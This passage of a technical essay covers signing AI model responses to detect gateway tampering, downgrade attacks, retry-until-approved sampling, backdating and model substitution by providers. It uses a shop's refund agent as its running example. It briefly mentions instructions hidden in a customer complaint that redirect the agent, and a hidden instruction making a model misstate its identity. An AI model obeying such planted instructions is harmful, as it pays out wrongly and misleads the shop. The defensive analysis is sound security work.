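Some clients can't reach the provider directly. A company may send all outgoing traffic through its gateway and install the gateway's certificate on employees' computers so the gateway can decrypt it. A connection to the provider's website would then seem secure, but the gateway could replace the key list in transit.

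For such networks, Luo and colleagues put the provider's key and signing policy in the client software itself. In sign-c, a small program called a shim runs beside the agent and checks each response before the agent sees it. The shim's publisher signs the whole package, including the key and the policy. Browsers similarly have a built-in list of websites they contact only over an encrypted connection, so an attacker can't trick them into using an unencrypted one on the first visit.

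If the shim can reach the provider, it can instead download the key and policy from a fixed address on the provider's domain. Either way, it has them before the first response arrives. Luo and colleagues then list everything a gateway could try if it wanted to change the agent's actions unnoticed:

| What the gateway does | What the shim finds |
|---|---|
| Removes the signature | No signature, although the stored policy requires one |
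| Forges a signature | A signature that doesn't verify with the stored key |
| Says that this provider doesn't sign | No signature, although the stored policy requires one |
| Sends the request to a model the shim has no key for | A signature from the wrong key |
| Refuses to forward anything | No response |

The shim rejects the response in the first four cases. In the last case, the gateway achieves only an interruption that the user can see.

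The fourth row depends on how the provider assigns its keys. If it uses one key for all its models, a gateway could switch to a cheaper model from the same provider and the key would still match. The client could detect the switch only if the request commitment included the model's name.

Refusal can also do more harm than the table shows. The gateway reads the model's answers, so it could deliver those that reject a refund and block those that approve one. The shop would see a series of errors, as if the provider were unreliable. It might try another gateway, or it might switch off signature checking to get its complaints desk working again.

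sign-c protects a user as soon as one provider signs and one shim has the right key, so the user doesn't have to wait for the rest of the industry. For native support, Luo and colleagues propose that providers put the signature in a response header. Clients could ignore a missing header until they had pinned the provider, and treat it as an attack afterwards.

This approach moves the client's trust from the network to the software package. If the gateway's operator also supplies the shim, the operator can ship a version with its own key. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the user would then need to get the software through a separate channel. A company that offers customers both a gateway and a ready-made agent would be able to substitute its own key in this way.

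### The provider's ordinary web certificate

*llm_sign* uses a key the provider already has, which avoids distributing new ones. Every HTTPS website has a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to a domain. Operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities. The provider signs each response with its web server's private key and sends the certificate with the response.

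The client checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected host, and that the signed key identifier matches the certificate's public key. It then verifies the signature over the request and response. The gateway can carry the certificate but can't misuse it, because it doesn't have the matching private key. The shop needs to know only the provider's domain name.

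The gateway also has a valid certificate, for its own domain, so the shop needs to compare the reported host name with that of the provider it chose. In the package's shortest example, the client passes the checking function only the response, not the host name it expects. If the function took the host name from the response, it would accept the gateway's own signature.

The package has an option for private networks that accepts whatever certificate comes with the response. This is convenient for testing, but it lets a gateway supply its own certificate. Another option skips certificates and uses a public key that the client obtained separately, which amounts to pinning the key.

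The documentation also describes an integration with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. An operator turns it on by giving vLLM the locations of its certificate and private key. vLLM then signs every chat response it sends whole, but not streamed ones. A client that pins a provider using this integration would have to stop using streams or accept them unsigned. The documentation credits the integration to kexinoh/vllm, a developer's own repository, so the standard version of vLLM may not include it.

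### Web certificates used for a second job

A web server normally uses its private key to prove its identity when a connection opens. *llm_sign* also uses this key to sign responses, so the signing software needs access to it. An attacker who broke into that software could both impersonate the provider's website and forge its responses. If responses had a separate signing key, stealing one key would allow only one of these attacks. Using one key for both purposes is also unsafe if someone can pass off a signature made for one as a signature made for the other.

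Signed exchanges, a format that lets a publisher sign a web page for other companies to deliver, require a certificate specially marked for that use. *llm_sign* is designed to work without one. This makes it easy to adopt, but also lets any server with a valid certificate for the provider's domain sign AI responses in the provider's name.

That may include servers belonging to another company. Many websites sit behind a content-delivery network, which receives visitors' connections on the site's behalf and so needs a private key for the site's domain. If an AI provider uses one, the network could sign a response that the provider never produced. If the network created the key, the provider may have no copy to sign with. The provider could get a second certificate for its model servers, but clients would still accept signatures made with the network's key.

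If a company has installed the corporate gateway's certificate authority on its computers, the gateway can issue a certificate for the provider's domain and use it to sign the 400-euro refund. A client that relies on the computer's list of authorities would accept the signature. Pinning the provider's key would let the client detect the forgery.

Web certificates are also becoming shorter-lived. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets their rules, limited new certificates to 200 days from March 2026. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. This is an advantage when checking a response that has just arrived, because the current certificate comes with the response and a stolen key soon becomes useless.

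Certificate expiry is a problem for old records. If a customer disputes a refund a year later, the certificate will have expired and an ordinary check will reject it. An arbitrator would have to check whether it was valid on the day of the signature, and would need evidence of that date besides the signer's word. An IETF draft describes certificates with no expiry date, which avoid this problem for long-lived documents. The signer creates a key, uses it once and destroys it. A provider that answers millions of requests a day would need a new certificate for each response, or would have to sign responses in large batches.

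### A public register

An email domain's owner can announce that its messages should be signed. The owner can use a standard called SPF to list the servers allowed to send the domain's mail, and another called DMARC to publish instructions for handling messages that fail the checks. Flores adapts both for AI providers.

In his design, an organisation called a registrar publishes a signed list of providers called the Serving Register. Each entry gives a provider's public keys, its web addresses, the models it is registered to serve and its signing policy. A policy of `all` means the provider signs every response, so the client treats an unsigned one as a downgrade. If the policy is `none`, the client reports that the response is unsigned and continues.

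The provider also publishes a short record in the internet's directory of domain names, DNS. In shortened form, it might look like this:

```
_airp.provider.example
    e = provider-entry
    r = https://register.example/airp
    p = all
    k = Ur9dK3xQ...
```

The client uses the first two values to choose the right entry and find the register, and `p` repeats the signing policy. The last value is a digest of the provider's public keys. Because of this digest, a thief with the registrar's private key couldn't forge a provider's responses just by adding an entry containing their own keys; they would also need to control the provider's domain. The thief could still mark an honest provider as revoked, or forge entries for providers that publish no digest.

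A gateway that deletes signatures may also block the client's DNS lookups. If a lookup fails, the client uses the policy in the register instead of assuming `none`. If both sources are available but disagree, the client follows `all`. Flores also recommends that the client remember past answers, so that it becomes suspicious if a provider suddenly seems to have stopped signing, though a client that has never dealt with the provider has no past answers to compare.

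For a streamed response, the provider sends one signature before the text and another at the end. The first lets the client check the provider's identity, the key and the named model before showing any text, but it doesn't cover the content. If the first signature is missing, the client can refuse the response immediately. If only the last is missing, the client reports an incomplete exchange, because the connection may have dropped.

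A response relayed by a gateway doesn't come from one of the provider's registered addresses. If the signature is valid, the client accepts the response but marks it as relayed and shows which address it contacted. Flores argues against refusing all such responses. Suppose the shop orders an expensive model and the gateway uses a cheaper one. The client can detect the substitution whether the gateway delivers the cheaper model's signed response, which names that model, or removes the signature, which triggers the downgrade warning.

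The draft's rules for the two most common streaming formats cover only the text meant for the user and leave out tool calls. This is a serious gap for agents, because a gateway could change a refund in a streamed tool call from 40 to 400 euros and both signatures would still verify. A provider would have to publish its own rules to close the gap.

The proposal is at an early stage. Flores (2026) published the first version of *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* on 3 August and replaced it four days later because another draft was already using the name AIDP. The IETF's site lists the first version as an individual submission, which anyone can make, with no sponsor inside the organisation. The current draft expires on 8 February 2027 unless he renews it.

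Flores has released client software that performs most of the checks, with a simulated provider to test them on. Two demonstration domains publish the DNS record, and a second party independently computed the same key digests for them. But no real register is operating, and Flores knows of no provider that signs its responses.

### Changing and revoking keys

Providers need to replace keys from time to time, and quickly if somebody steals one. The designs differ in how soon clients would find out. Guan and Luo and colleagues say little about theft, so some of these answers follow from how each design delivers its keys:

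| Design | Planned replacement | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| AEX | The provider adds the new key to its list and keeps the old one there for a while | The provider removes the key, and clients find out at their next download |
| sign-c, with the key in the software | Every user needs an update before the provider switches | Old installations trust the key until somebody updates them |
| *llm_sign* | The new certificate arrives with the next response | The authority revokes the certificate, but the client has to check for this |
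| Serving Register | The register lists both keys during the change | The registrar marks the key as compromised |

Shipping keys with the software gives the strongest protection against a gateway, but it is the slowest way to change a key. If a provider replaced its key overnight, every shim without the update would reject genuine responses. The publisher could include a spare public key in each release, while the provider keeps the matching private key offline until it is needed.

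Flores has the most detailed rules. When a provider stops using a key, the registrar marks it as retired, and signatures from before the retirement date remain valid. If someone else may have the key, the registrar marks it as compromised, and every signature made with it fails. This includes signatures dated before the theft, because a thief can put any date on a forged response.

He also recommends that each copy of the register expire after an hour. If the registrar issues a copy at noon and learns at 12:05 that a key has been stolen, some clients will trust that key until one o'clock. A shorter limit would reduce this risk, but a shorter outage of the registrar's server would then be enough to stop the shop from verifying any response, because clients must not rely on an expired copy.

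### One model, several clouds

Model developers often let cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to their models too. If the cloud company runs the model, the developer may never see the request and so can't sign the answer. A shop whose gateway can send requests to the developer or to either of two clouds therefore needs three keys.

Each cloud company could sign in its own name. The shop would then know who handled the request, but it would have to find and update a key for every company it uses. Or the developer could list a separate key for each cloud among its own keys. Flores's register allows several keys per entry, and one DNS record is enough even if a provider uses servers it doesn't run. The developer could then revoke one cloud's key without affecting the others. But each cloud could sign in the developer's name, and the developer would have to answer for responses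 it never saw.

Mixing signed and unsigned services makes a downgrade possible again. Suppose the shop accepts the same model from three clouds, only two of which sign their responses. The gateway could claim that the two signing clouds had timed out, change the refund to 400 euros and present the altered response as the third cloud's unsigned answer, without ever contacting that cloud. Pinning doesn't catch this, because the shop has told its software not to expect a signature from the third cloud. The shop could still use that cloud to draft replies to customers, but its software should refuse any unsigned refund call.

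## What can the signatures settle in a dispute, and what do they expose?

A shop that has the provider's key and refuses unsigned refund calls can usually stop an altered refund before any money leaves. If a payment does go wrong and the companies involved blame one another, an arbitrator who trusts none of them can check the signatures on the records, but so can anyone who steals those records.

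### Six disputes over one refund

Suppose the parties disagree about order 1842. Q is again the commitment to the shop's request, and D40 and D400 are the commitments to responses with refunds of 40 and 400 euros, respectively. The arbitrator has already established which public key belongs to whom.

| What really happened | What the signed records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway changed 40 to 400 | The provider signed D40 | Whether the gateway or the shop made the change, unless the gateway signed D400 |
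| The shop invented a response for 400 euros | The shop has no provider signature on D400 | Whether the provider signs every response |
| The provider denies a response it sent | The provider's key signed D40 | Whether somebody else was using the key |
| The gateway dropped the response | The provider signed a response | Whether the response ever reached the gateway |
| The provider and the gateway colluded | Whatever the two chose to sign | What they really sent, and when |
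| A thief stole the provider's signing key | Somebody with the key signed | Which signatures are genuine |

If the gateway changed the amount, the provider can clear itself by pointing to D40. The shop can't prove the change with its own copy of the response, because it could have edited that copy. A gateway signature on D40 weakens the shop's case, since it supports the gateway's claim to have forwarded 40 euros. The shop can prove its case only with the gateway's signature on D400, so it should refuse any response that arrives without a gateway signature on exactly what it received. A dishonest gateway then has to sign the altered response, which gives the shop its proof, or the shop will refuse it.

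If the shop invented the response, the provider's best defence is a public promise to sign every response. Without that promise, the shop can claim that the provider left this one unsigned. The shop could also get a genuine signature by trickery, for example by asking the model to repeat, word for word, a call that refunds 400 euros. The arbitrator should therefore also ask for the request and check it against the signed request commitment. For a stream, the arbitrator should insist on the final signature, because a checkpoint doesn't show how the response ended.

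No signature can show that a message arrived. The gateway could sign an acknowledgement for the provider, and the shop could sign one for the gateway, but any acknowledgement can go missing too. Wang and Tian therefore claim that each confirmed response is authentic, but not that every response arrives, that the log is complete, or that the scheme stops either side from taking what it is owed and withholding what it owes.

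Collusion between the provider and the gateway is harder to deal with. Both know the shop's request, so they can compute Q and sign D400 months later. If the shop kept the original signature on D40, the arbitrator has two signed answers to one request. That looks odd but doesn't prove collusion, because a provider can honestly answer the same request twice. The colluders could also invent a request, because the basic scheme doesn't require the shop to sign anything. A shop that signs its own requests can at least deny the ones it didn't sign.

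If a thief has the provider's key, Flores's rule that clients reject every signature made with it would also invalidate the shop's genuine evidence for the 40 euros. A provider that regretted a response could exploit this by falsely reporting its key stolen. Independent evidence that the signature existed a month before the reported theft would help the shop whether or not the theft was real.

### Records that nobody produces

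Each signature covers one exchange, so 50 valid records don't show that only 50 exchanges took place. For example, the model might have rejected a refund request twice before approving it, and whoever hands over the records could leave out the two rejections.

The provider could number each response and sign the number. If the shop had records 17 and 19, the arbitrator would ask for 18. But the provider usually sees only the gateway's account, which serves many customers, so the shop might receive numbers 17, 42 and 96 with nothing missing. The provider would need to keep a separate count for each client, identified by something such as a public key that the client puts in its requests. The request commitment would have to cover this key so that the gateway couldn't replace it unnoticed.

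Numbering the records doesn't reveal whether any are missing from the end. A shop with 51 records can hide the last one and present the other 50 as complete. Linking each record to the hash of the previous one, as AEX does with chunks, has the same weakness. A signed total, such as a statement that this client received 51 responses on 5 December, would reveal the omission. The arbitrator would still depend on the provider to count honestly.

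### Asking again until the answer suits

In 2025, a blockchain developer asked OpenAI to sign its responses in *Feature suggestion*, a thread on the company's forum. The developer's platform sends at least 13 copies of every request to an outside service, and a proxy merges them into one to save money. Anyone who stole the proxy's password could replace the answer. In a follow-up, the developer pointed out that a hacked proxy could also send the same question several times and forward only the response the attacker preferred.

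This works because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it approves a doubtful refund in 10% of its answers. If a gateway asks ten times, the probability of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it asks 20 times, the probability is about 88%. Every response has a valid signature. A nonce doesn't help, because the gateway can send the same one each time, and every response will still match Q.

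The developer's remedy is a single-use identifier that the client chooses. The provider answers only the first request that contains it and returns the identifier with the response. The gateway can still ask the question under other identifiers, but the shop will refuse those answers if the signature covers the identifier.

The provider would have to enforce this across all its customers' accounts, because a gateway may have several and could use the identifier once in each. If the shop allows two providers, the gateway gets two chances, since neither provider can see the other's requests. Retries give it more chances, because the gateway can drop a rejection, report a timeout and wait for the shop to ask again under a new identifier. After one or two reported timeouts, the shop should give the complaint to an employee.

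A genuine network failure would also use up the identifier. The provider could resend the first signed response instead of returning an error. The shop could then retry safely, and the gateway would gain nothing by repeating the request. But the provider would have to store the response for a while, which conflicts with zero data retention. A service that always gives the same output for the same request, as Eigen Labs says EigenAI does, avoids the problem without storing anything.

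The shop can mislead an arbitrator in the same way, by asking the model repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants and showing only that one. The provider's signed total would reveal the extra attempts.

### Signatures with false dates

If the provider and the gateway cooperate, they can sign a response in December and date it June, and both signatures will verify.

An independent time-stamping service makes this harder. The shop sends it a digest of the signed record, and the service signs the digest together with the current time. This shows that the record existed by then. A record dated June whose earliest timestamp is from December is suspicious, though an honest company may have forgotten to get it timestamped sooner.

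To show that it was signed recently, a record must contain a value that nobody could have known earlier. A timestamp alone can't show this, because it could have been added long after the signing. The shop's fresh nonce convinces the shop, but an arbitrator can't tell when the shop generated it. A random value that a public service issues every few minutes would convince both. If a signed record contains a value published at 10:00 and has an independent timestamp of 10:05, the signer must have signed it between those times.

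### Logs that can only grow

The IETF has standardised a more general remedy, SCITT. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a transparency service that keeps an append-only log of signed statements. The service can't delete, change or reorder entries without leaving evidence. SCITT is designed for statements about software, such as security scan results, but it works for other content too.

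When someone submits a signed statement, the service verifies the signature and applies its published rules. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt, even if the service is offline.

In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the receipt for the last of eight entries contains three hashes. The log hashes its entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until it has a single value for the entire log, called the root. If the shop's record is entry 8, the shop computes h8 from the record, takes h7, h56 and h1234 from the receipt, and works upwards. In simplified form:

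```
h78   = H(h7 ‖ h8)
h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the service's signature verifies for this root, the record was in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to a receipt, so a receipt from a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

To insert a response into last June's part of the log, the provider and the gateway would need the log operator's help, and the insertion would change every later root. Anyone who had kept an older root or receipt could expose the insertion. A dishonest operator could instead show different versions of the log to different people, but auditors can discover this by comparing what they received.

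Birkholz and colleagues warn that signers can register only some of their statements, or none, and that the order of log entries may differ from the order of signing. They advise recipients to reject any statement without a receipt from a service the recipient trusts. The shop could follow this advice for refunds above 200 euros, so that no response could trigger one without first appearing in the log. The log still wouldn't contain responses that a gateway discarded, and the shop might have to wait for the receipt, because the service may issue it some time after registration.

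The shop can use a log without the provider's help, because clients may register other parties' statements. AEX's signatures aren't in COSE, the format that SCITT requires, so the shop would have to wrap each record in its own signed statement.

The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page dates the architecture to June 2026 and lists it as a proposed standard. The IETF was still editing the standard interface for these services, and one of the receipt formats was on its steering group's agenda for 17 December. A draft profile for AI agents would link the records of an agent's actions in a hash chain and register them in such a log.

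### A valid signature on a false statement

Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a signed statement proves only who produced it. The statement can still be false, whether it is the model's claim that a mug arrived broken or the provider's claim about which model ran.

A log makes corrections visible, because the provider can register a new statement about the same response while the old one stays in the log. Other parties can add their own evidence. A courier might register a delivery report that describes the parcel as undamaged, but the arbitrator still has to decide whom to believe.

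### Investigating an agent that went wrong

Suppose the shop's agent pays out 30 refunds of 400 euros overnight, each for an order worth 40 euros. With complete signed records, an investigator can compare each payment with the tool call that the provider signed. If the signed calls contain 400 euros, the error arose at the provider or in the request. If they contain 40 euros, the amount changed after signing. If some payments have no signed call, the investigator should examine the shop's own software.

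The requests are useful too, because an agent normally resends the whole conversation. Each request commitment therefore authenticates everything the agent had sent the model by that point, including the results of earlier tool calls. The investigator could go through the requests in order and find the first one with an unusual instruction, perhaps one that a customer had hidden in a complaint. This works only if somebody kept the text to check against the digests, because nobody can reconstruct the text from them.

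The investigator would still not know:

- whether the agent ran a tool call, because the signatures end when the response arrives
- why the model produced the call
- whether the provider added hidden instructions, which Guan says AEX can't rule out
- whether the agent also used another gateway or account, with records that nobody has mentioned.

The investigator can answer some of these questions from the shop's logs and the bank's payment records. The investigator should get the provider's and the gateway's records directly from those companies, because the shop may have reasons to get rid of some of its own.

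### Guessing a short answer from its digest

Keeping only digests seems like a good way to protect customers' privacy. For short answers, it often isn't. Suppose the shop asks the model to reply to each complaint with "approve" or "reject", and an outside auditor stores the signed records without the text. A curious employee of the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Write out the response with the answer "approve" and fill in the other fields.
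2. Convert it to canonical form, add AEX's purpose tag and compute the digest.
3. Compare the result with the signed output commitment.
4. If they differ, try "reject".

The employee needs at most two hashes, but filling in the other fields exactly is difficult. The attack fails if the response has a long random ID that the employee doesn't know. But nobody treats these IDs as secrets, and they may appear in support tickets or error logs. Luo and colleagues' execution contract leaves out the response ID, which makes guessing easier.

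Wang and Tian describe the same attack on a request that has two possible contents. They point out that the length of the response, which their public records also contain, can be enough by itself, since "approve" is one letter longer than "reject". The attacker then doesn't have to break the hash function or the encryption. Wang and Tian prove only that their encrypted channels reveal nothing beyond what the records and the visible traffic already give away.

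Guan recommends hard-to-guess nonces partly to prevent such attacks on requests. But the provider copies the nonce into the signed record, so anyone who holds the whole record can include it in every guess. The nonce also has no effect on the output commitment of a complete response. For a stream, it has an indirect effect, because the hash chain starts from the request commitment. The protection therefore depends on what the attacker has:

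| The attacker has | Request | Complete response | Streamed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the commitment | The nonce prevents guessing | The nonce doesn't help | The nonce prevents guessing |
| The whole signed record | The nonce doesn't help | The nonce doesn't help | The nonce doesn't help |

Even when the request nonce doesn't prevent guessing, it stops an attacker from preparing one table of likely requests and using it on thousands of records.

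A better solution is a salted commitment, which keeps the random value, the salt, out of the signed record. The provider generates a fresh salt for each response and sends it to the client separately from the record. With a 128-bit salt, the auditor's employee would have to try each answer with up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ different salts. In a dispute, the shop gives the arbitrator the text and the salt. Deleting the nonce from stored AEX records would probably not have the same effect, because the signature appears to cover the statement that contains the nonce.

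A salt doesn't hide the response's length or token count, so the record would have to leave those out or round them. Guan also warns that transform receipts can reveal which intermediaries handled a message and what kind of change they made. For example, a reader could learn that a gateway had redacted a response, even without learning what it removed.

### The case against permanent proof

Salts don't help if the thief also has the text. The signature then makes the theft more valuable, because it proves to everyone that the text is genuine. For example, a customer might have explained a late complaint by mentioning a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The customer or the shop could otherwise say that a leaked conversation was a forgery, but the signature lets a blackmailer prove that it is real.

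Email users already have this problem. DKIM was designed to let the receiving server check a message on arrival, but the signatures stay in mailboxes for years. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, describes how WikiLeaks used them in 2016 to show that emails stolen from the US Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman were authentic. The Associated Press has since released a tool for such checks. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's designers, has called this lasting proof an unintended flaw.

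Matthew Green, a cryptographer and co-author of KeyForge, asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so a signature on a leaked email would no longer prove anything. Signatures on new emails would be safe because their key would still be secret. diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, cites Green's appeal and announces a tool that automatically replaces keys and publishes the old ones. In *dkim privates*, another domain owner says they have published their old keys for over three years.

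The idea didn't spread far. Michael Thomas, another of DKIM's designers, wrote in 2024 that he knew of no results from the calls to publish keys. Levine (2024), in *Microsoft missing public DNS TXT entry for DKIM records (msn.com)*, replied with a DNS record that links to a published key for one of his own domains.

Opponents of publishing old DKIM keys argue that permanent proof protects people too. Someone who receives a threat by email can prove who sent it, and the victim of a forged leak can point to the missing signature. Once the old keys are public, a forger can produce a fake that passes the check, and many people won't know that the check has become worthless. They also doubt that DKIM has encouraged anyone to steal email.

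A shop that pays on a model's instruction has good reason to want lasting proof of that instruction. But someone who asks a chatbot about an illness probably doesn't want such proof of the conversation, and may not know that the provider signs it.

### Signatures that expire

Specter and colleagues designed two systems that keep DKIM's protection against forged senders but let the proof of who sent a message expire. In KeyForge, after a set time, the sender publishes a small amount of data that lets anyone forge signatures for the past period, while future signatures stay secure. KeyForge signs faster than DKIM with 2048-bit RSA keys and uses 42% less bandwidth.

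A second system, TimeForge, replaces the signature with a proof that the sender either signed the message or has a trusted timestamp from after a certain date. Nobody can have such a timestamp before that date, so until then the proof shows that the sender signed. Once the date passes, anyone can get one, and the proof no longer shows who signed.

The right delay depends on what the signature is for. An AI client checks a response within seconds, so a provider could let signatures on ordinary conversations expire after a day, but a dispute about a refund may begin months later. A provider could therefore publish its conversation key every day and keep a separate key for tool calls secret. Guan's format already lets a signer list several keys.

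Specter and colleagues considered frequent key changes unworkable for email, because many administrators update DNS records by hand and other servers keep old copies. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Thinking About DKIM and Surveillance* disagreed, citing ESNI, a web privacy system whose keys change every hour. Frequent changes might be easier still for AI providers, who would only have to update a key list on their own website.

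Expiring signatures protect against a thief who copies an old archive, but not against one who reads the messages as they arrive, when the signatures are still valid. The participant in the thread thought the first kind of theft mattered more, since most leaks come from stored collections.

Publishing the provider's signing key to make stolen signatures worthless as proof also conflicts with the remedies for backdating. If the shop registers a signed response in a public log, the receipt shows that the signature existed before the provider published the key. A thief who steals the text, the signature and the receipt can therefore still prove that the response is genuine, even if the log holds only a hash. Evidence that would convince an arbitrator next year would also work for a thief, so the shop should register refund calls and leave ordinary conversations out of the log.

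A designated-verifier signature avoids lasting proof from the start. It convinces only one recipient, because that recipient could have produced the same signature. Specter and colleagues ruled this out for email, since the sender often doesn't know the final recipient or their key. An AI client could include its public key in the request. The shop could then detect any change by the gateway, but the signature would be no more useful to an arbitrator than a message authentication code.

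### Showing only part of a record

In most disputes about order 1842, the arbitrator needs the order number and the amount but not the customer's medical history. With selective disclosure, the provider commits to each part of the response separately:

```
d1 = SHA-256(JCS([salt1, "order", 1842]))
d2 = SHA-256(JCS([salt2, "amount_eur", 40]))
d3 = SHA-256(JCS([salt3, "explanation", "The mug arrived..."]))

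signed statement: Q, d1, d2, d3
```

The shop gives the arbitrator the signed statement, the order number, the amount, and the first two salts. The arbitrator recomputes d1 and d2 and verifies the signature. Without the third salt, the arbitrator can't test guesses against d3, so the explanation stays hidden.

Each part needs its own salt. If all three used the same one, the shop would reveal it along with the amount, and the arbitrator could use it to test guesses at the explanation.

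The shop could still mislead the arbitrator by leaving out, for instance, a sentence in which the model advised against the refund. But the arbitrator can see that the statement contains a third digest and ask for the corresponding text. Q covers the customer's complaint as well as the shop's instructions, so the shop could show its instructions without the complaint only if the provider also committed to parts of the request separately.

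### Evidence that has to last

A dispute may begin years after the refund, when the provider has replaced its keys and the gateway has closed down. Guan says that old public keys should stay available for as long as clients may need to check signatures under their own rules or the expiry date in the record. A shop that expects disputes shouldn't rely on this. For each refund it should keep:

- the complete request and response, with any salts, the nonce and the choice of covered fields
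- all the signatures and receipts
- the public keys, with evidence of whose they were at the time.

Along with Wang and Tian's records, an arbitrator needs the contract, the operator's policy and the price list that applied on the day. The arbitrator can then check an old charge against the old prices.

Signature algorithms can also weaken over time. If someone finds a way to forge the kind of signature the provider used, a forger could produce a record dated before the discovery, and nobody could tell it from a real one. The usual remedy is to get a new timestamp before the old algorithm fails. A time-stamping service signs the whole record, including the old signature, with a stronger algorithm, so later readers can see that the record existed while forging the old signature was still infeasible. The shop has to repeat this every time an algorithm in the latest timestamp becomes weak.

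SCITT supports part of this process. A transparency service can issue a new receipt for an old entry, and the new receipt may use a different key and signing algorithm. If the service's key is stolen, the service can return the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts. The shop would then have to register any records added after that point again.

If researchers learn to create two responses with the same SHA-256 digest, a dishonest provider could prepare one with a figure of 40 euros and another with 400, sign their shared digest and later claim to have sent either. A stronger signature over that digest would still cover both versions. To protect its records, the shop has to hash the full text again with a stronger function and get a timestamp on the new digest before such pairs become feasible. It can do this only if it has kept the text, so the records that last longest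 as evidence would also do the most harm in a leak.

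## Can the signatures show which model ran?

The signatures can't show which model ran, because the provider writes the model's name in the signed record. Suppose the shop pays for a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The provider instead runs a cheaper model with 8 billion parameters, which approves a 400-euro refund that the larger model would have rejected. The provider writes the larger model's name in the response and signs it. Both signatures verify because the response came from the provider and nobody changed it on the way, so the shop pays the refund.

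*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways for a provider to save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, shortening the conversation the model sees, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. The hardest to notice is quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run and barely changes its answers. Song rejects signed receipts as a remedy because each is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Luo and colleagues don't try to defend against a provider that controls the model's parameters.

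A provider may substitute a model for reasons other than fraud. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a busy provider may send some requests to a less heavily loaded version of the model. The customer still doesn't get the model stated in the response.

### What the signature does add

The signature ties the false claim to the provider. If someone later shows that the small model wrote the answer, the provider can't deny having named the large one or blame a gateway for the switch. Without signatures, as in the audit of unofficial resellers, any company along the way could have caused a mismatch.

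Signed answers are also better material for a test. The shop can give 1,000 of them to an arbitrator, who can check that the provider issued every one. But the shop could have picked the oddest answers, so it would be safer for the arbitrator to choose and send the prompts.

The statement should give the model's exact version and number format, so that it is false if the provider runs a different one. If it contains only a marketing name, the provider can argue that a quantised version is still the same model. A digest of the weights would be even more precise, but a provider that lies about the name can also copy the large model's digest into the small model's response.

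All this helps only if some test can expose the lie.

### Testing the answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing in 2024. The tester needs a trusted copy of the advertised model. They send the same prompts to the provider and to the copy, collect several answers from each, and calculate how different the two sets are. In the version that Cai and colleagues used, the calculation is:

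```
D = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)
```

Here a and a′ are two of the provider's answers, b and b′ are two of the copy's, and k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same set agree at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sets also agree at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

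To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two new sets, recomputes D and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of at least 6, the tester concludes that the models differ.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of changes, meaning it typically caught a real difference about three times in four. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

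A mismatch doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Cai and colleagues warn that different serving software can make the same model look different, even at a reputable provider. They also found that the test had little power to detect quantised versions of small models, and that a provider could defeat it on larger models by cheating only sometimes. When a quantised model wrote 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

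The same audit tried several other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train software to recognise a model's writing style | About 50% correct on quantised models, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may give its family, but not reliably its size, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name |
| Compare exam scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and a quantised version scored 77.84% |
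| Turn off randomness and compare answers word for word | No exact match in 100 questions |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave each token | The strongest signal, but many providers don't report enough of them |

A provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

Later work had more success detecting quantisation from text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) ran a simple classifier on answers released by Gao and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 1.00 and 0.99 at detecting two quantised versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but only 0.53 and 0.45 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Whether text reveals quantisation evidently depends on the model and the prompts.

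*One Token Is Enough* describes a cheaper fingerprint. The tester asks an everyday question that the model answers in a single token, repeats it many times, and records how often each answer appears. The provider can't easily recognise such a question as a test, and it would have to imitate the advertised model much more generally to fake the frequencies.

These tests are much weaker for closed models, whose weights only the developer has. As *From Models to Services* explains, an outsider can compare the service only with its own earlier answers. That can reveal a change, but a provider that used the small model from the first day would look consistent.

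A match also doesn't show that the answer reached the client unchanged. Luo and colleagues had their gateway alter a tool call and then ask the same model to rewrite the surrounding text. Model Equality Testing flagged only 54.2% of these runs, because the right model had written most of the text. It flagged 90.0% of runs in which the gateway changed the request instead. An agent therefore needs the provider's signature even if it can identify the model perfectly.

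### Committing to the model's internal activity

With every response, a provider could commit to some of the model's activations as well as the final text, and let somebody check them later. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text, and they depend on the model's weights.

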